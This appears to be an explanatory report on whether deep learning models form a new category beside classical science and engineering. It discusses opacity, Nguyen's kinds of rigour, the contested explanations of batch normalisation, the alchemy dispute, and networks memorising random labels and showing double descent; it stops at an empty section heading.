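# Whether deep learning models are a new category beside classical science and engineering, and what understanding they require

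## The question and its terms

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. The programs are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A procedure called training sets these numbers. Trained networks now translate text, write software, predict the shapes of proteins and hold conversations. The networks that hold conversations are large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

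The people who make a neural network can write its training procedure in a few lines and read every number in the finished program, but for the most part they cannot explain why those numbers produce the answers they do. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what this implies. Some conclude that learned models (programs whose behaviour depends on numbers found by training) belong neither with the things science studies nor with the things engineers build. Others think deep learning is a young science, or that existing statistics and engineering already cover learned models, even if these are harder to understand than their usual subjects. The answer matters to anyone deciding how much to require of a model before relying on it.

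### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard description of a neural network. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. Its output goes to neurons in the next layer, until the last layer produces the answer. Designers choose the architecture, which is the number of neurons and how they connect, but not the weights. An architecture therefore allows an enormous family of possible programs, and training selects one of them.

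The dataset supplies examples, for instance photographs of animals, each paired with the animal's name. The task comes down to a score, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. The learning rule then changes the weights so that the loss falls. In its basic form, gradient descent, it reads

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is all the weights together, which start out random, t is the step number, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move.

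For example, suppose a program has a single weight w and computes w × x, and its only training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 6. The loss is the squared error, and w starts at 1. The program outputs 2, four short of the target, so the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so raising w would lower the loss steeply. With η = 0.1, the rule moves w to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. Another step moves w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network applies the same kind of update to millions or even trillions of weights.

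Researchers then try the network on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. If it does well, it generalises, and they usually put it to use. If it does badly, they change settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and train again. For an LLM, the training data are text, and the right answer is the next word in the text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give the kind of reply that human raters prefer.

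### What the makers know, and what they do not

Simon and colleagues stress that "nothing about the learning process is hidden": an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step. Deep learning researchers also know the equations that govern this process from the start, whereas researchers in many other fields have to infer a complex system's equations from observations.

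Anyone with access to the one-weight program can understand it. The weight ends at 3 because the right answer is three times the input, and a training answer of 8 instead of 6 would have made it 4. Training also sets each weight in a large network, but nobody can explain those values in this way.

Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, distinguishes two gaps in what people know about LLMs. The first concerns abilities that nobody trained for. LLMs are trained only to predict words, yet their predictions come to depend on whether a sentence is grammatical, or on what a character in a story knows. Researchers have hypotheses about why such by-products appear, but no good theory of which ones to expect. Whether a model that passes a grammar test really has grammar is also disputed, but Trott treats that as a separate question. The second gap concerns how a model's weights produce its behaviour.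 Researchers know exactly what calculation each component performs and roughly what each type of component is for, but they can only find out which behaviours a particular component serves by experiment, after training has finished. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these components and try to explain what each does.

Trott does not know how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does, whereas for an LLM there is no such person. A reviewer of one of Trott's manuscripts objected that the field already knows, more or less, how these models work. The reviewer has a point if "how it works" means the sequence of operations, but why those operations produce a correct translation is still an open question.

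### What people expect of science and of engineering

Science, as most people picture it, explains systems that nobody designed. Its best theories also explain far more than the cases that first suggested them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of gravity, which explains both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. An engineer starts from a specification and can give a reason for each part. For example, a beam's thickness is chosen for the load it carries.

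A trained model fits neither picture well. People made it for a purpose, so it is not a natural object. Nguyen adds that the field keeps creating its own subject matter, since each new generation of models brings new abilities and failures to explain. Nor did anyone build the model to a specification in the engineer's sense. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, says in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people can train a network to classify images, though nobody can write a program to do it. Programmers rely on training largely because they cannot fully specify, for example, what makes a picture a picture of a dog.

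Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compares neural networks with ordinary software by what people do with each. Both run in the same way, as a sequence of instructions, but a programmer writes ordinary code, while a training procedure tunes a network. Understanding them also differs, because people can read ordinary code or ask whoever wrote it. A programmer can also prove, though perhaps with great effort, that ordinary code matches its specification. For a network, one can check that the multiplications and additions are correct, but this is not what people want to know.

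These contrasts are with an ideal, though, and established fields often fall short of it. Nguyen points out that doctors get reliable results from treatments whose mechanism they only partly understand. Petricek grants that understanding a very large conventional program is already different from understanding a small one. So a poor fit with the textbook picture of engineering does not by itself make learned models a new category.

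### "Grown more than they are built"

The popular form of the claim is that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses this saying in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and credits it to Olah, a fellow co-founder. Amodei compares training to raising a plant or a bacterial colony. The grower sets the conditions, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

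The saying has spread widely. In September 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) to explain why developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would design conventional software. A 2026 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional calls it a truism and agrees with it, but draws a milder conclusion than Amodei does. It concludes that the situation has a precedent, because people knew that steam engines worked long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Amodei softens the claim in a footnote, which lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain.

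The metaphor is half right as a description. It conveys that people can create something without controlling how it turns out. But Trott, who has used it himself, complains that it leaves out what exactly people fail to understand. It also misleads about how much access developers have to a network's workings. They have the equivalent of a growing plant's full equations and a record of its every molecule, which no biologist has.

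### Three positions

The names of the three positions below are this report's own shorthand. The people listed under them do not use these names, and several fit their position only in part.

On the separate-category view, learned models differ in kind from the objects of science and the products of engineering, and need their own methods and standards. Petricek comes close to this view. He finds that making, understanding and verifying differ between the two sorts of program, although he can imagine future tools that work on both. The philosopher Paul Humphreys went further. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), he held that computational systems amount to a new scientific authority, with ways of representing the world that people may be unable to translate into their own terms. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because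 Humphreys neglected important parts of a machine-learning project that scientists still control.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, that for systems like these practice has to come before theory and may stay ahead of it permanently. Its main evidence is that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already studying next-letter prediction in 1948, yet no theory in the following seventy years predicted that pushing it to its extreme would produce reasoning and conversation. This history shows that theory has lagged behind practice, but it is weak evidence that theory will never catch up.

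On the young-science view, deep learning is an ordinary science at an early stage, so its theory should be expected to lag behind the technology. Simon and colleagues argue for this view most plainly. They concede that present understanding is "primitive" and that practitioners still find most of their methods by trial and error. But steam engines came before thermodynamics, and builders got aircraft to fly by trial and error before aerodynamic theory caught up. Simon and colleagues expect the same in deep learning, in the form of a mathematical theory of training that they call learning mechanics. The precedents show that theory can catch up with a technology, but not that it will in this case, and anyone choosing precedents in hindsight will tend to pick technologies whose theory did arrive.

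On the continuity view, deep learning requires no new science. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the behaviour which supposedly forced a rethink of statistics also occurs in much simpler models, and that decades-old mathematical frameworks describe it. Despite the title, he makes this claim only about generalisation and accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other respects, such as the way networks form their own internal representations of the data. Using models that predict well but explain little also predates deep learning. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recalls that in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. One group wanted simple models that explain the data, while the other wanted whatever predicts the data, however complicated.

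An author can hold different positions on different matters, and Wilson nearly does. The positions conflict only where they are about the same question: whether present tools are already good enough for some purpose, whether there are signs that better ones are coming, or whether there is a reason in principle to expect neither.

### Opacity and understanding

From here on, opacity means that a person can inspect every step of a computation and still not grasp why it gives its result. Simon and colleagues use the word for hidden parts, so they can write that the obstacle to a theory is complexity and not opacity. Stein and Raidl treat complexity as a cause of opacity. The two papers largely agree about the facts but use the term differently.

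Philosophers took the idea of opacity from Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, quote his 2004 remark that most steps in many simulations "are not open to direct inspection and verification". There are too many steps for a person to follow. Ratti quotes a stricter definition from 2011. A process is essentially opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X, given X's nature, cannot know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process (those that bear on knowing whether and why its result is right). Opacity in this sense depends on the agent and on what the agent needs to know. A being with unlimited powers of calculation might find nothing opaque, and a person who needs to know very little about a process may be able to learn it.

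Scientists used opaque programs before deep learning, which counts somewhat against the separate-category view. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Eric Winsberg on climate models, whose own developers do not always know which features explain a success or a failure. Petricek offers a reply of sorts, that somebody wrote each line of an ordinary program and at some point knew why, while explaining one weight in a network would mean going back through the entire training process.

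Later writers distinguish kinds of opacity. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity, which concerns the real-world patterns that the finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which concerns how the weights evolved during training. Florian Boge and Anders Søgaard make related but not identical distinctions between training and the trained model. Secrecy is a separate problem, because a company that withholds its weights could end it by publishing them.

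Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties. Small differences in the random starting weights can lead to very different outcomes. Training involves feedback, because the current weights determine the gradient, which then changes the weights. The course of training is also sensitive to the data. Networks learn through these properties, so removing them would change how networks learn, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. The young-science view could still be right. Simon and colleagues want laws for aggregate quantities such as the loss, much as physicists describe a gas without following each particle, and such laws could hold even if nobody could understand the path of a single weight.

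Philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding, as Stein and Raidl note. For Michael Strevens, a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it, so accurate forecasts alone are not enough. Henk de Regt emphasizes intelligibility, which means that scientists can use a theory well enough to see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The one-weight program meets both standards, because anyone can say why the weight ends at 3 and which way it would move if the data changed. For a large network, an explanation could be correct but intelligible to nobody, for example if it ran to a million steps.

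Some philosophers doubt that users always need understanding of either sort. Doboszewski and Elder agree with those who say that scientists can establish a method's reliability without knowing how it works, as they have long done with instruments such as microscopes. But in black hole imaging, they say, astronomers should trust an opaque learned method only where other methods check its results independently. Ratti describes the kind of error that makes such checks necessary. A network can sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy by picking up non-medical information that happens to be in the image files, but its accuracy will last only as long as new images contain the same information.

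### Rigour in place of understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers the most useful scheme for sorting these complaints. He divides rigour in AI into three kinds. Conceptual rigour is clarity about basic terms, most notoriously "intelligence". Epistemic rigour covers the standards by which a field comes to know things, which he divides into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Operational rigour is the ability to build and deploy systems that meet defined performance standards, through testing, monitoring and robust design.

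All engineers practise operational rigour, which in aeronautics keeps an aircraft within limits that theory has already established. Nguyen argues that AI developers often have no theory that constrains how their systems behave or predicts how they will fail, so operational rigour in their field "substitutes for" prior understanding. Developers measure a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and shape its behaviour with further training and safety procedures. Because they can also optimise a model against the measures they judge it by, its performance can improve quickly without any progress in explaining it. This is what critics have in mind when they call the field alchemy.

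Nguyen does not think AI has to be this way. Researchers in the older symbolic tradition wrote explicit rules and could trace what their programs did, but the programs broke down outside narrow settings. He also accepts that deep learning already has some partial theory, which puts his view closer to the young-science view than the word "substitutes" might suggest.

Testing is a better substitute for understanding the more closely the test resembles the use. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set full of pastures would not have exposed the fault. His one outright exception to the primacy of operational rigour is alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on their designers' values or for the benefit of people. For alignment, the developer has to know what a powerful system will not do, even in conditions that no test reproduced,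 and Nguyen concludes that good test scores cannot establish this.

### Four questions for any case

General claims about whether anyone "understands" deep learning tend to conflate several things. Asking four questions about a particular model or method separates them.

1. What could people predict before they looked? This might be the final loss of a training run, or the model's answer to a new kind of input.
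2. What did anyone explain? An explanation says why the thing happens and supports claims about what would have happened otherwise.
3. What could anyone guarantee? A guarantee shows that some outcome will not occur within stated conditions. A long run of good test results falls short of that.
4. How much of this did the purpose require?

The last question keeps the first three from requiring complete understanding in every case. In the Windows on Theory essay's example from genetics, a researcher who wants to pick out a few genes to study in the laboratory will get little from a complicated black box, however accurate. Someone who wants only the prediction can use the same box without asking how many genes went into it.

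## Batch normalisation: a method that worked before it was explained

In 2015 two Google researchers, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, published batch normalisation, a small addition to neural networks that made them train much faster. It soon became a default part of most deep learning models. Ioffe and Szegedy also explained why they thought it worked, but researchers came to doubt that explanation and still disagree about what should replace it.

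### What the method does

When training changes the weights in a network's early layers, the inputs to later layers change too, and in a deep network small changes can grow as they pass through. Developers used to manage this by choosing the random starting weights carefully and keeping the learning rate low, which slowed training.

Batch normalisation resets the scale of the values inside the network at every step. Networks usually train on a small batch of examples at a time. Suppose that a neuron computes the values x₁ to xₘ for the m examples in a batch, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). The method then computes

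x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)  and  yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights.

For a batch of four examples, a neuron might produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is also 5, and its square root is about 2.24. Subtracting 5 from each value and dividing by 2.24 gives about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The neuron then multiplies each result by γ and adds β. If γ is 2 and β is 1, it passes on about −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. If γ is 2.24 and β is 5, it passes on the original values, so the network can still compute whatever it could before. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data instead of the batch's own mean and variance, so that its output for one input does not depend on the others in the batch.

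Part of the benefit follows from algebra. If the weights feeding this neuron grew tenfold, its values would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, and normalisation would turn them into the same four numbers as before. The gradient for the larger weights would also be ten times smaller, which restrains further growth.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, tested the method on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalisation alone more than halved this, to 13.3 million. When they also raised the learning rate fivefold and changed several other settings, the network needed only 2.1 million. The headline figure of 14 times fewer steps therefore comes from all these changes together, but the combination depended on batch normalisation, because the original network broke down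 at the higher learning rate.

### The explanation and its test

In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs a system receives in use are distributed differently from those it was trained on. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the same idea to the layers inside a network. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep shifting as the earlier weights change, so the layer has to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

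Their direct evidence came from a small network that reads handwritten digits. The inputs to one typical neuron drifted a good deal in the ordinary network but stayed much steadier in the normalised one, which was also more accurate. Their explanation predicts this, but the same result would appear if the steadiness were a side effect of normalisation and not the cause of the better accuracy. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that they defined the shift only vaguely, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

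Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation improves training by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They trained three versions of a standard image network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added straight after each normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a non-unit variance, both of which changed at every step, so it put back the instability that the method was supposed to remove. The layer inputs in the noisy network were less stable than those in the network without batch normalisation, but it trained much better than that network and almost as well as the one with plain batch normalisation.

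This is strong evidence that batch normalisation does not help by making inputs steadier. Shifting inputs can still do harm, since the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of internal covariate shift more relevant to training. For each layer, they measured how much its gradient changed after all the earlier layers had updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network that used only multiplication and addition. The ordinary version had almost no shift. In the normalised version, the gradients before and after the updates were nearly unrelated, yet it trained far better.

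The old explanation is still taught despite this evidence. *Machine Learning* (2025) introduces batch normalisation as a remedy for internal covariate shift. So does *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target".

### A smoother landscape, perhaps

In place of covariate shift, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that neither the loss nor its gradient changes abruptly as the weights move. The one-weight program from the previous section shows why this would help. At a learning rate of 0.1, its weight approaches 3. At 0.3, the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, then to about 8.5, landing further from 3 each time. The gradient changes by 8 for every unit the weight moves, so training diverges whenever the learning rate exceeds 2/8, or 0.25. If the gradient changed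 more slowly, training could use a larger learning rate without diverging.

They supported the proposal with measurements and a proof. At each training step, they moved along the direction of the gradient and recorded how much the gradient changed on the way. Early in training it changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalisation. The proof compares a network with an identical one that has a single normalisation layer added. Write gᵢ for how fast the loss rises with a neuron's value on example i, and ĝᵢ for the same quantity after adding the layer. Then

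Σĝᵢ² ≤ (γ²/σ²) [Σgᵢ² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²]

The two terms after the minus signs are squares, so they can only reduce the total. As long as γ is no larger than σ, the loss is therefore no steeper with the layer than without it. The theorem covers only one layer at one moment, so the claim that this makes a whole network train faster still rests on the measurements.

Other researchers had reservations about the proposal. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) includes a version of the theorem and says it gives a considerable reduction "in certain situations". *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift but objects that a thorough conclusion about the landscape would require knowing its curvature in every direction. It favours a different explanation, that the method helps by separating the length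 of a neuron's weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust the two independently.

The most damaging evidence comes from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which repeated the smoothness measurement while training on the full dataset at every step instead of on batches. With or without batch normalisation, the rate at which the gradient changed along the path began near zero, then jumped to 2/η and stayed there. Above that value, steps of size η diverge, as in the one-weight example. So the learning rate fixed the smoothness along the path, and batch normalisation did not improve it. Ordinary training uses batches, so this does not refute Santurkar and colleagues outright, but it rules out the simplest version of their explanation.

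### Transformers without normalisation

The transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, uses a relative of the method called layer normalisation. It takes the mean and variance over the numbers that represent a single word or word piece, and not over a batch. For years hardly anyone built a transformer without it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted what went into and came out of these layers in trained networks, and found that many of the plots formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme ones. So they replaced each normalisation layer with a fixed S-shaped function,

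DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and training adjusts α. This function, Dynamic Tanh, never computes a mean or a variance.

It worked about as well as normalisation. An image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% with layer normalisation. Language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters ended training with losses within 0.01 of the normalised versions, although they needed an extra adjustable number near the input and careful starting values for α. The squashing was essential, because training collapsed when Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept α.

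The result counts against any explanation that makes the computed mean and variance necessary. Dynamic Tanh does not hold the mean and variance of a layer's inputs fixed, as the covariate-shift account requires. The smoothness theorem does not apply to it, because the proof uses the normalisation formula. It also lacks the exact invariance to the size of the weights on which the length-and-direction account relies. Those accounts could still be right about batch normalisation, since two methods can help for different reasons. Zhu and colleagues also found that α closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so training had partly restored the rescaling they had removed.

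The function also failed in the kind of network for which Ioffe and Szegedy invented batch normalisation. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, accuracy dropped from 76.2% with batch normalisation to 68.9% with the function. Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that this may be because normalisation layers are more frequent in such networks. Batch normalisation is still not strictly necessary there, since other researchers had trained strong ResNets without it by combining special starting weights, constraints on the weights and a cap on the gradients.

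Later work has improved the replacement faster than the explanation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large search over candidate functions, in which the best, another S-shaped curve, outperformed layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) calculates that gradients grow faster through the deep layers when such functions replace normalisation, which should make training more sensitive to its settings. This fits the trouble that Zhu and colleagues had with language models. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) finds that the last normalisation layer has a separate function, which is to stop training from inflating the scale of the outputs. If layers in different places do different things, it may be a mistake to look for a single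 reason why normalisation works.

### The alchemy dispute

Santurkar and colleagues ran their test soon after a public quarrel about this kind of ignorance. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, and gave batch normalisation as one of his examples. He granted that alchemists had discovered useful things, including metallurgy and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he worried about systems that govern healthcare and could influence elections, and wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

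Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook and later became one of Zhu's co-authors, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. Criticising deep learning for its lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". LeCun also thought such criticism dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, because nobody could prove that training would converge, even though the networks worked.

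Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and said he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems", mainly so that newcomers could learn what experts know by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they meant better experiments more than new mathematics, and that stage panic had made Rahimi leave out a sentence praising how well batch normalisation works. They also conceded that one of their examples of unstable training came from an ordinary software bug. LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, noting that even the equations of fluid flow have no general closed-form solution. But engineers still use those equations to predict the flow around a wing, so prediction does not always require a closed-form solution.

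The noise test is the kind of simple experiment Rahimi was asking for. Santurkar and colleagues cite the talk and thank both speakers for comments on a draft. So the complaint did some good, and nobody had to stop using batch normalisation in the meantime.

In February 2019 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a one-day event called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?". In his summary in the programme, the Institute's *Deep Learning* (2019), LeCun repeats the historical argument but concedes more. He calls trial and error legitimate but inefficient, and asks the field to find "the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence". He also warns that general theories have limited practical implications.

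### What steam engineers knew

LeCun, whose argument Simon and colleagues also use for the young-science view, is right about the order of events for steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Nguyen claims nearly the opposite, that in traditional sciences reliable technology typically comes from theory. Neither claim fits the early engines well, because their builders lacked thermodynamics but knew a good deal of other physics.

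In Newcomen's engine, steam condensed inside a cylinder and left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston in. Experimenters had measured atmospheric pressure in the previous century, so an engineer could multiply it by the area of the piston to find the greatest force the engine could exert before building it. Watt saw that the engine wasted much of its steam reheating the cylinder after every stroke. He reasoned that condensing the steam in a separate vessel would save fuel, and it did. His firm was so sure of the saving that it charged many customers a third of the value of the coal they saved.

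Thermodynamics showed that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with the temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, that is about 16%. Trial and error could never have established this limit, because any failure to do better might have been the builder's fault. But the theory did not make engines safe. Boilers went on exploding long after 1850, and the remedies were mostly pressure tests, inspections and construction codes.

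The aeroplane is a weaker example for LeCun, who wrote in 2019 only that aerodynamics "largely" followed it. The Wright brothers started from a known formula for lift, found that their gliders produced less lift than the published figures implied, and built a wind tunnel to measure small model wings. They had no full theory of why a wing lifts, but they could estimate a new wing's lift before flying it.

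Parts of deep learning have reached a similar stage. Developers can estimate a large model's loss from small training runs, much as the Wrights worked from model wings, and there is some theory about how to choose learning rates. Normalisation is further behind. Watt's explanation was incomplete but correct, and he used it to decide which part to change. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation also led them to a useful change, and they correctly expected it to allow higher learning rates, but the explanation was probably wrong. Eleven years after their paper, there is no agreed explanation for Zhu and colleagues' results, and it took experiments to discover that an S-shaped function can replace normalisation in a transformer but not in ResNet-50.

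This record gives little support to the separate-category view. Researchers stated a hypothesis, tested it with a controlled experiment and largely dropped it, as they would in any science. The record better supports the young-science view, although it also shows that a decade of work on one small component can end without a settled theory.

Developers could use batch normalisation without an explanation because they can see whether it works. They add it to speed up training, a training run shows whether it did, and a failure wastes some computing time. Users of some other technologies don't get this kind of feedback. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post, compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. People who relied on a broken cipher often couldn't tell, since their encrypted messages still arrived and still looked like nonsense. Rahimi's worry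 about healthcare and elections is about finished models, whose mistakes can be just as hard to notice. The success of batch normalisation does not resolve that worry, because a network can train quickly and score well on its tests but still make mistakes on a patient unlike any in them.

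## Networks that memorise random labels: does statistical theory still apply?

People rely on a trained model because they expect it to do about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Statistical learning theory uses mathematics to study when that expectation is justified. A 2016 experiment on ordinary image networks showed that the theory's best-known results could not explain why such networks do well on new examples. Researchers still disagree about whether explaining deep learning requires a new theory or just a less familiar part of the old one.

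### The textbook account

The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same source. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets a new one wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between these two errors.

If someone picks a model before looking at the data, its training error will probably be close to its true error, for the same reason that opinion polls work. With n examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks the model after looking at the data, and anyone who tries enough models will find one that fits by luck. The standard remedy, which the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak describes in Windows on Theory's *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, is to add up the chance of a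 misleading result over every model that training could have produced. The number of models grows roughly exponentially with the number of parameters, so the total stays small only if there are fewer parameters than examples.

Theorists later replaced this count with capacity, which measures how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity usually grows with the number of parameters, but the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter and infinite capacity (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). The central theorem is that training error is a dependable guide to true error, whatever the source of the data, if and only if capacity is finite. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows.

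Statisticians concluded from this that test error should follow a U-shaped curve as capacity rises, because a model family with too little capacity misses the pattern in the data and one with too much also fits the noise. Wilson quotes a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

### The experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that each show one of ten things, such as a frog, a ship or a truck. The collection has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. A frog might now be labelled "truck", and no rule connected the images to their labels.

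A small version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, taking only a few times longer than usual. The researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down badly. On the test images the network scored 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted every training image, but it scored 85.75% on the test. Some other networks fell slightly short on the random labels, with the worst matching 99.34% of them. A larger network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The networks could even fit images of pure noise.

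The random-label results are evidence against one possible defence of the textbook account, that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what an architecture allows. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if this were true, the training error on random labels should have been high, because a simple family could not have matched them.

The experiment also shows the limits of any bound that depends only on the architecture and training procedure, which were the same in both runs. Such a bound must hold for the random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points, so it cannot guarantee a gap of less than 90 points for the true labels, where the gap was 14. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to the main measures of capacity and to uniform stability, which measures how much changing one training example can change the trained model.

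Another possible explanation was regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by keeping weights small. When Zhang and colleagues switched these techniques off, Inception's test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%, so regularisation helped but could not explain most of the network's success.

None of this contradicts a theorem. Limited capacity is needed for a guarantee that holds whatever the data, but a model can do well without that guarantee. Fitting the training data isn't enough to make a model generalise, though. Barak describes how to make a network that fits a set of correctly labelled images and still does worse than chance on new ones, by training it on that set together with nineteen times as many images that have wrong labels. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and for some reason training tends to find one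 that generalises.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied how test error changes as a model grows past the point where it can fit all its training data. They used a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the last layer. Each first-layer unit supplies one feature, and the number of features sets the model's size. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits.

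As Belkin and colleagues added features, the test error at first followed the textbook curve, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every training example exactly, and its predictions there were no better than guesses. With more features, the training error stayed at zero but the test error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The researchers named this pattern double descent.

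At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may be huge. Beyond the peak, many settings fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. Suppose the only training example has one feature, with the value 0.1, and a correct output of 1. The weight has to be 10, so a new example whose feature is 0.3 gets an output of 3. If a second feature with the value 1 is added to the training example, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.1 and 0.99. Raising the first feature from 0.1 to 0.3 then raises the output by only about 0.02. Extra features let the model fit the data without extreme weights, which makes its predictions smoother.

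Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for ordinary two-layer networks and for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. Others had seen it earlier, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989. Some statisticians argue that the second descent disappears for several of the simpler methods if one measures capacity properly, though they have not tested this on deep networks. The explanation also depends on smooth functions suiting the task, which Belkin and colleagues assume for their datasets. It shows why a larger model can be better, but not that it always will be.

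### Barak's case for a different kind of learning

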